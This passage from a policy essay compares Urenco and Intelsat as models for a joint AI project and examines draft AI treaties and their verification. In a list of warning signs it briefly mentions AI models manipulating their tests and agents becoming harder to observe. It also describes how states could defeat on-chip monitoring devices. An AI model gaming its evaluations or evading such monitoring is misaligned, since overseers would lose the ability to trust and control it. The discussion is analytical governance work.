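The committee's control over technology did not prevent a theft. From 1972 to 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked at FDO, an Amsterdam contractor that developed manufacturing methods for the Dutch centrifuge laboratory. According to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch website on nuclear energy, an internal Dutch inquiry concluded that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, probably including an advanced design called the 4M. Pakistan used the technology in its weapons programme. In 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya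 and Iran, and the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported that inspectors in Libya had found equipment based on Urenco's designs.

The Dutch government was more cautious in the version of the inquiry it published in 1980. It said investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secrets, but that Pakistan had plausibly obtained them through him (Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*).

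Britain seems to have learned of the breach late. The Joint Committee discussed the allegations in June 1979. In January 1980, the MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to inform her government, according to Hansard (1980), the British parliamentary record. She replied that she could not discuss the inquiry's findings, which the Dutch had shared in confidence.

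Joint ownership meant that a lapse in one country exposed the work of all three, though it did not cause the theft, since a purely Dutch programme could have used the same contractor. A veto over exports also does little to stop someone who already has the drawings.

The partners later tightened security. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco’s Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, explain that the Enrichment Technology Company, owned equally by Urenco and a French nuclear company, now holds the centrifuge designs. Most of the centrifuge plants are "black boxes", whose operators can run the machines without knowing how they work. This allowed Urenco to open a plant in New Mexico in 2010 while sharing only a little classified information with a few people there. A joint AI project could similarly let members use a model without giving them its weights.

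### Shares that were hard to sell

By 2013 all the owners were willing to sell. Britain wanted to reduce its debt, and the two utilities had little use for an enrichment company after Germany decided to give up nuclear power. The Netherlands agreed in principle, provided a sale would not endanger non-proliferation, nuclear safety or the supply of fuel, according to the Dutch government's *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (2013).

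To make sure of this, the Dutch wanted the three governments to have rights that overrode those of shareholders. Governments would approve each buyer and the size of its holding, and could veto later sales, dismiss directors who created a security risk and, if necessary, take away a shareholder's votes. The other owners and some possible buyers replied that nobody would want shares on these terms.

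The talks collapsed in October 2016. Sterling and Steitz report in *Urenco restructuring collapses as German owners block deal* that the last proposal would have let Britain sell its third but ruled out a stock-market listing. E.ON and RWE, private companies that each owned a sixth of Urenco, blocked the sale because the proposal's terms would have lowered the value of their shares. The treaty had protected the technology, but it also made the shares hard to trade. Private investors in an AI company would dislike that just as much.

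### Fuel for British submarines

In June 2026 the British government asked Urenco to help it produce reactor fuel for defence, which means highly enriched uranium for submarines. Britain has relied on the United States for this material since 1962. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) links the request to doubts about future American supplies.

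The treaty forbids the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs, but it does not mention submarine fuel. The panel expects Britain to build a separate military plant with centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company. The partners could instruct their representatives in that company to vote against supplying the centrifuges. The Dutch government instead told its parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. The German government said in July that the plans complied with the treaty and that Britain did not intend to use uranium enriched in Germany, according to Dagens PS's *Tyskland kan köpa uranjätte för 44 miljarder*.

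Käckenhoff and Hansen (2026) reported in *Medien* in November that the military work gave E.ON and RWE another reason to sell their third of Urenco. Germany now plans to buy it and has set aside up to €4 billion in its draft budget, although the purchase is unlikely to be final before mid-2027 (Reuters' *L'Allemagne envisagerait de racheter les participations de RWE et d'E.ON*). According to Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, Britain had asked Berlin to keep the company European-owned, and German officials acted quickly after hearing of American interest in the shares.

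Germany could have vetoed an American buyer in the Joint Committee without spending anything, but the utilities would then have been left owning shares they didn't want. In this case, a government's purchase of shares would help preserve an international arrangement. It would also help one partner's armed forces, though the three countries did not found Urenco for that purpose. Members of a joint civil AI project would have to decide in advance whether one of them could ask it to do military work.

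### Votes that followed telephone calls

National control came before international agreement in Intelsat's case. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, told the government it planned its own satellite network. Officials feared a private monopoly that would serve mainly rich countries, but they wanted to win over poorer ones in the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created a new private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations. Telecommunications companies held half its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. The government also controlled every American rocket that could launch a satellite (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025), so AT&T could not have gone ahead without it.

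In 1964 the United States and its partners signed the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, which the UK government published in 1966. Each member received a quota based on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The quota set the member's share of the costs, the satellites and the votes. COMSAT, which represented the United States and managed the system, had 61 per cent (Forethought gives 60.1). Britain had 8.4 per cent, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. Of the first budget of $200 million, the American share was $122 million and the British share $16.8 million.

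A simple majority settled routine questions, so the United States, with 61 votes, could win those alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in all. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so they could not pass any of these without the United States. To block a decision the United States wanted, they had to withhold more than 26.5 votes. Britain, France and West Germany together had only 20.6, but they could block a decision if Canada and Australia joined them (27.1). All the European members together could also do so, with 30.5.

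Europe's veto over the most important early decisions was only temporary. If the members had not agreed within 60 days on matters such as the design, budget or launch of the first global system, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so with their help the United States could overrule a united Europe. Forethought reports that American negotiators had insisted on including these three countries as a counterweight.

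New members weakened Europe further. They could receive quotas totalling up to 17 per cent, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. If the newcomers received the full 17 per cent, the United States would still have 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent, and the European founders would have only 25.3 per cent. The newcomers' 17 votes would be more than enough to give the United States the extra 12.5 it needed.

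### How the United States gave up its majority

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. That year the members began to negotiate permanent rules, as the interim agreement required. Europeans had accepted American dominance in 1964 partly because they expected to bargain from a stronger position once they had caught up in technology.

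The new treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), still linked votes to use, but no member of the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The treaty aimed for a board of about 20. An important decision now needed the support of either four members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three members, however few votes they had.

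| | At the start, 1964 | If newcomers had reached their limit | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 | about 50.6 | at most 40 |
| Needed for an important decision | 73.5 votes | about 63.1 votes | Two-thirds of votes from at least four board members, or all members but three |
| Could the US block alone? | Yes | Yes | No, it needed three other members |
| Votes others needed to block | More than 26.5 | More than about 36.9 | More than a third, from at least four members |

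On a board of 20, for example, 17 members could outvote the United States even though it had 40 per cent of the vote. COMSAT also lost its permanent role as manager, and the treaty included a procedure for members that wanted to set up separate satellite systems.

The United States could have prevented this. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the treaty could take effect only after two-thirds of the member states, holding two-thirds of the quotas, had accepted it. The old rules would have stayed in force until then. But Washington had promised to renegotiate in return for early control, and by 1969 it had the global system it wanted. As Fearon's model would predict, the governments had settled quickly in 1964, when everyone knew the terms were temporary.

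Intelsat lost its near-monopoly as members launched regional satellites in the 1980s and companies laid fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American government's reason to support Intelsat, and in 2001 the members turned it into a private company. If a joint AI project broke up, someone would have to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, a problem that did not arise when Intelsat was privatised.

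### Three designs for a joint AI project

Many proposals take as their model CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund. A CERN for AI would be a joint project like the planned European Frontier AI Initiative. But CERN publishes its results, while a frontier laboratory might have to keep its most important ones secret. Forethought, a research group, adds that people will use advanced AI mainly for commerce, so a scientific laboratory is not a close match.

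A multinational consortium would be more like Urenco, a company whose shares belong to several governments or to businesses they choose. Forethought prefers Intelsat as a model for how governments could jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), though it does not claim that they should. It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically useful mental work. Under the Intelsat model, the United States would keep most control, and allies would get access to the technology and some influence over important decisions.

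Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends a single project with a monopoly on developing AGI. A small group of democracies would found it, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. The monopoly is meant to give members time to make AGI safe without racing one another.

A monopoly also concentrates power, and the proposal tries to stop the leading country from using that power to become a dictatorship. Voting rules alone would not prevent this, because the United States would win every simple majority with 52 per cent of the votes, and even a two-thirds rule would protect its partners only while it obeyed it. If all the chips and weights were on American soil, an American government could keep them. The proposal would therefore spread control of both among the members. They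 might divide the digital keys needed to run a model among several countries, although a member with enough computing power of its own could still try to train a replacement.

Spreading access makes secrets harder to keep. A reader of a forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it would be hard or impossible to stop the technology leaking from a multilateral project, and thought this could be enough to rule one out. The Khan case supports this concern, though a national laboratory can leak too. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few founders, perhaps the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would leave out the Netherlands and Taiwan, which could demand a lot in return for cooperating because their companies ASML and TSMC are essential to making advanced chips.

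Part of Intelsat's appeal is how quickly it was set up. The interim agreement came only two years after the American law, because Washington negotiated with a small group and postponed the hardest questions. The permanent rules took four years, from the first conference in 1969 until they came into force in 1973. AI is developing so fast that even an interim agreement reached as quickly as Intelsat's might come late unless governments had drafted it beforehand.

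China is the biggest difference from the 1960s. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but the Soviets were behind in communications satellites and had little need for an international network. Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones. A project of democracies could ban frontier training on its members' territory without slowing China, and Beijing might reasonably see the project as an alliance to win the AI race. Forethought accepts that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but expects a small group of allies to be much easier to organise. Such a group could still agree separate limits with China, and would then need the same verification as a single government would.

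### Bringing in the existing companies

Congress created COMSAT before any company had a commercial satellite business, so AT&T gave up only a plan. OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving up products with millions of customers. America's partners paid $78 million, or 39 per cent of Intelsat's first budget. Buying 39 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $710 billion at their 2026 valuations, not counting Google, Meta and xAI.

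Governments could hire AI companies instead of buying them. Intelsat owned its satellites but paid private manufacturers to design and build them. A joint AI body could likewise own the models and pay developers to train them. Companies that expect to earn far more from their own models would probably refuse unless the law stopped them from training models independently.

Another way would be to leave the companies in private hands and encourage people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. This would spread the profits and could give foreign governments a reason to want American companies to succeed. But those governments would not have a veto, and would have to trust American regulators to stop a company that tried to use AGI to seize power.

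Urenco's committee looks like the most practical part of either model to copy. Each government could nominate its existing developers, as Germany nominated private shareholders. A joint committee could then decide who receives model weights, where the largest data centres go and who may buy a controlling stake in a developer. The companies would stay separate and keep their customers. Investors would object, as E.ON and RWE did, particularly now that OpenAI and Anthropic want to sell shares to the public. A government with licensing power could overrule them by requiring licensed developers to obey the committee. The United States has no law granting that power yet, so it could offer its partners a seat on the committee but could not promise that American developers would follow the committee's directives.

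## Draft treaties on advanced AI and how they would be verified

Researchers have drafted several agreements that governments might want after an AI disaster. The least restrictive would have the American and Chinese armed forces keep people in charge of certain attacks. The strictest would ban training any new model as large as the leading ones of 2025. That ban would be based on the number of operations used in training, and better training methods can make such a limit ineffective within a few years.

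### A ban run by two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete treaty of 15 articles, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of mental work, until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for such a prohibition. Scher and colleagues describe how one might work, but accept that no government is ready to sign.

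The United States and China would make up the Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Both countries would have to agree to every decision. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its proposals.

The treaty sorts new training runs by size:

- Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer submits its code, its training data and an estimate of the operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
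- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, training is forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The ban is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and was already public when the researchers wrote. They set the limit low because nobody can tell in advance how large a model must be to be dangerous. They also limit further training of older models to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so that nobody can get round the ban by building on a published model.

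Governments would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, and place it in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored building and use it remotely.

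Members could not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. They could do the same to members that cheat. All members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory. The threat is therefore most credible against weaker states.

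Members would normally approve chip sales to one another, so Chinese companies could buy the advanced chips that the United States now restricts. They could use these chips only to run existing models or for smaller training runs. This access would give China a reason to join that trade penalties alone could not. Sales of chipmaking machines would still need US approval.

The draft is weakest on inspections of suspicious sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council agreed unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries' intelligence services everything the technical body learns, but if those services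 found a suspicious building, they would have no guaranteed way to look inside.

### New laws at home

No existing American law would let the government carry out this treaty. Export law does not cover training by Americans inside the United States, so Congress would have to ban the largest runs directly. It would also have to make owners register their chips, and compensate them if the government took their property. Foreign inspectors would need an exemption from the rule on deemed exports.

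Each member would also need an agency to enforce limits on research. The treaty bans or controls work on better general training methods, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. The agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and take charge of accidental discoveries. Scher and colleagues cite the American rules on atomic secrets as a precedent, but courts have never fully tested those rules. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a ban violated free speech. AI researchers would also object on free speech grounds.

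China could probably impose the research limits faster, since it relies more on administrative orders. It would still need new rules for training, which its registration system does not cover.

The treaty requires governments to have licensing power over training, chips and research. It does not require them to own a developer, and owning a stake in one would not give them that power. A public stake might even make ratification harder, because much of the value of OpenAI and Anthropic depends on models they have not yet built.

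### Soldiers, warning signs and an agency

In September 2026, the Brookings Institution's *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American view by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese view by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also proposes a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the same words for different practices.

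The plan contains no compute threshold and no inspectors. Both governments could carry it out without any power over their developers, since they command their own armed forces. But neither could easily verify the other's compliance, because the victim of a cyberattack cannot tell whether an officer or a program started it.

Strong central control could also make the hotline less useful. Chinese officials did not answer American calls on an existing military line in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. An exchange of automated cyberattacks could be over by then.

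Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, would have the United States and China agree on when to brake instead of how fast to go. They would choose warning signs in advance, and when the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. The signs could include:

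- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself;
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power;
- changes that leave people less able to see what AI agents are doing.

Most of these signs would still work if training became much cheaper, which is an advantage over a compute threshold. But they are visible mainly inside the companies, and people can disagree about what they mean, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department did about the jailbreak of Fable 5. Two rival governments would need to define each sign precisely, perhaps as a score on a named test. Each would also need the legal power to halt a training run while the other government watched to see whether it did so.

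In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could require audits, inspect systems and restrict how developers used them. The proposal leaves open questions such as who appoints the inspectors and which governments can overrule them. Scher and colleagues try to settle these questions in the articles of their draft treaty.

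### Counting chips and finding data centres

A government that wants to check compliance with a limit on AI training would start with the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could compare these companies' production and sales records with the chips that each country declares.

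A small error in counting chips would matter a great deal. Suppose a country owned the equivalent of 10 million H100s and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 100,000, gathered in one place, could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under three hours and 10<sup>26</sup> in 12 days. The gap could easily be this large, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

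Export licences help with verification because they leave a record of who bought which chips. State control is less helpful when a country makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, because its rival would have to trust the records of factories that take orders from the government it suspects.

The next step is to find the data centres. Large ones have big electrical substations and give off a lot of heat, both of which satellites can detect. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Inspectors would also have to visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, in case someone had secretly converted one into a data centre. A cluster of 1,000 chips uses only about 0.7 megawatts, so it is much easier to hide.

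Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly clusters of different sizes could break their limit and when members would have found them:

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Registered by | Can satellites help find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | Somewhat |
| 100 | about 4 months | day 100 | No |
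| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | No |
| 1 | 32 years | never | No |

The registration deadline for the smaller clusters falls at about the time a cheater could finish a forbidden run, so the schedule has almost no slack.

Governments could already use sales records, satellites and power data to help verify a treaty. Satellites can observe another country's data centres without its government's permission, whoever owns them. But if a data centre is on a military base, a rival government may see the building without learning what it is for.

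### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to tell training from ordinary use. They can install cameras and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. They can also slow the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so slow connections make large training runs impractical but still allow people to use a model. The operator can also declare each job, and inspectors can rerun some of them to check whether the results match.

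Much of this verification resembles work that the International Atomic Energy Agency already does with more than 1,400 cameras. The equipment exists, but the methods for AI are new, and inspectors would need constant physical access at first. A licensing law would make that access easier to arrange. For example, American nuclear power stations cannot operate without a licence, and each has two resident government inspectors.

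Secret work makes verification harder. The draft treaty allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners at sensitive sites. This might avoid the need for a blanket right of refusal like the one Congress gave the president over chemical inspections. But automated monitoring is less developed than in-person inspection, and the treaty would rely on it most where a rival has most reason to suspect cheating.

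Devices built into chips could eventually replace many visits. A chip might report its location, keep a record of its work or stop working unless several governments renewed its permission. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that devices able to resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. A year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress. AI Frontiers describes ways a state might defeat such devices, such as extracting a chip's secret keys or using a laser to change individual bits.

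A government with licensing power could order manufacturers to put these devices in every new chip. But if that government decided to cheat, it could also have the best tools for breaking them, especially in a data centre it owns. Neither country would want its rival to design devices that can shut off its chips. The two countries would probably have to develop the devices together, and it would make sense to start before they agreed on any limit.

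### Looking over researchers' shoulders

The *AI Frontiers* article proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies instead of relying on new devices. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but not change them. Companies already keep most of this material, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes. AI agents could search these records for suspicious activity. Inspectors could then enforce rules that nobody can check by monitoring chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision.

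This method is technically ready. One objection is that it would give away all of a company's trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that a foreign state can steal them anyway, through spies, hackers and employees who change jobs. But an inspector would get a complete and organized set, whereas a thief gets only some of the secrets and cannot be sure whether any are missing.

The article also points out that American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases for more than two decades and counted nuclear warheads by hand. Secrecy therefore does not always rule out inspection. However, reading a developer's code would show inspectors how its AI works, while counting warheads does not reveal how the weapons work. A developer would also have to separate any classified work from the rest before its government could let inspectors in.

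Inspectors inside declared companies cannot see a hidden project, so verification would also rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track where most of them work. American and Chinese officials would interview these staff, and treaty members would offer asylum to anyone who exposed a violation. The researchers rate whistleblowers as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size, including those far too small for satellites to find.

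State control weakens whistleblowing more than any other verification method. The treaty would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers at private companies, but someone who reveals a classified programme may still go to prison unless the government also changes its secrecy laws. An offer of asylum would do little to help a Chinese engineer whose employer has collected their passport, as DeepSeek reportedly did with some of its staff.

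### A limit that shrinks

All these methods check whether a developer has stayed below a set number of operations. The same limit will permit more capable models over time, as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues assume that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the factor is about six.

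If a treaty set a cap *C* and efficiency improved by a factor *g* each year, the cap would have to fall to *C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years to hold capability constant. For a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the results are:

| | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, if efficiency triples each year | 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
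| Cap, if efficiency grows sixfold each year | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

The smallest cluster that inspectors have to find shrinks at the same rate. With sixfold progress each year, the draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to fewer than three after one year and to less than half a chip after two. Yet Scher and colleagues do not expect governments ever to register single chips. In two years, 16 hidden H100s can perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. After about two years and seven months of sixfold annual progress, 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be enough to train a model that had needed 10<sup>26</sup> at the start.

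Real progress is less regular than this. The transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Progress might also slow under a treaty, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas. For the same reason, controlling a country's total supply of chips may be a stronger restraint than capping each training run.

### Lower caps, less research or better tests

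The simplest response to this erosion is to lower the cap regularly. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore let the cap weaken by withholding approval. A treaty could instead lower the cap automatically each year unless both countries agreed to stop. Neither country could then block the reductions alone, but this would not help inspectors find ever smaller clusters.

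Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the research itself. If their restrictions cut annual efficiency gains from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> would have to fall only to about 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years, instead of 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Such restrictions are hard to enforce because a few people with ordinary computers can work on algorithms in secret. AI can increasingly do this work too. In August 2025, the researchers concentrated on training, which made sense because they thought existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. By the researchers' own reasoning, a treaty signed now would also need to control what people do with finished models, which is harder to monitor.

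The third reply is to test what a model can do. The technical body could require tests of any model trained with permission and use the results to adjust the limits. Tests measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they come after training, when the weights already exist and someone could steal them. The body could use a low compute threshold to choose which models to test, then base its next steps on the results. Anthropic's proposal to Congress works roughly this way.

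Common tests might also be easier to agree on than a ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would gain from sharing their methods, since China has spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing and may well make the next advance in testing. Licensing makes such tests enforceable because a developer must pass them before releasing a model. But a government that also owned the developer or used its models for intelligence work might not want to share a bad result.

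### The case against a treaty

Opponents mostly argue, as David Sacks has, that nobody could verify whether China was complying. Asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats his answer as an example of the assurance dilemma, its term for the commitment problem between rivals.

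Satellites and sales records can reveal the largest data centres, so Sacks is wrong about those. He is closer to the truth about small clusters and secret research, and each gain in efficiency strengthens his argument. A verifiable limit on training is probably easier to reach now than in two years.

Governments could also abuse the powers a treaty gave them. Scher and colleagues admit that a state could misuse a system that gathers chips in a few places and keeps track of researchers. They think letting the race continue is more dangerous, because a handful of people might end up controlling superintelligence. Someone who agrees with them could still worry about giving these powers to a government that already restricts its citizens' speech and travel.

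Others think a treaty is the wrong aim for now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the new dialogue as an arms control negotiation. Chris McGuire would like the dialogue to lead to some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's, while Paul Triolo suggests that it could create a way to manage crises. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither government has the offices it needs to write and carry out an agreement. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry has formal responsibility for AI, while the US divides the work among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

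Scher and colleagues also outline a slower route to their treaty, which starts with declarations and secure lines of communication. The incident channel that both governments announced in September fits this early stage, as described in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Next, the two countries would notify each other before very large training runs and exchange confidential lists of their data centres. Each government could compare the other's declarations with its own satellite images and chip records, though neither would have to limit development. To declare American training runs, Washington would need a reliable way to learn about them, such as the reporting requirement that President Trump revoked in 2025.
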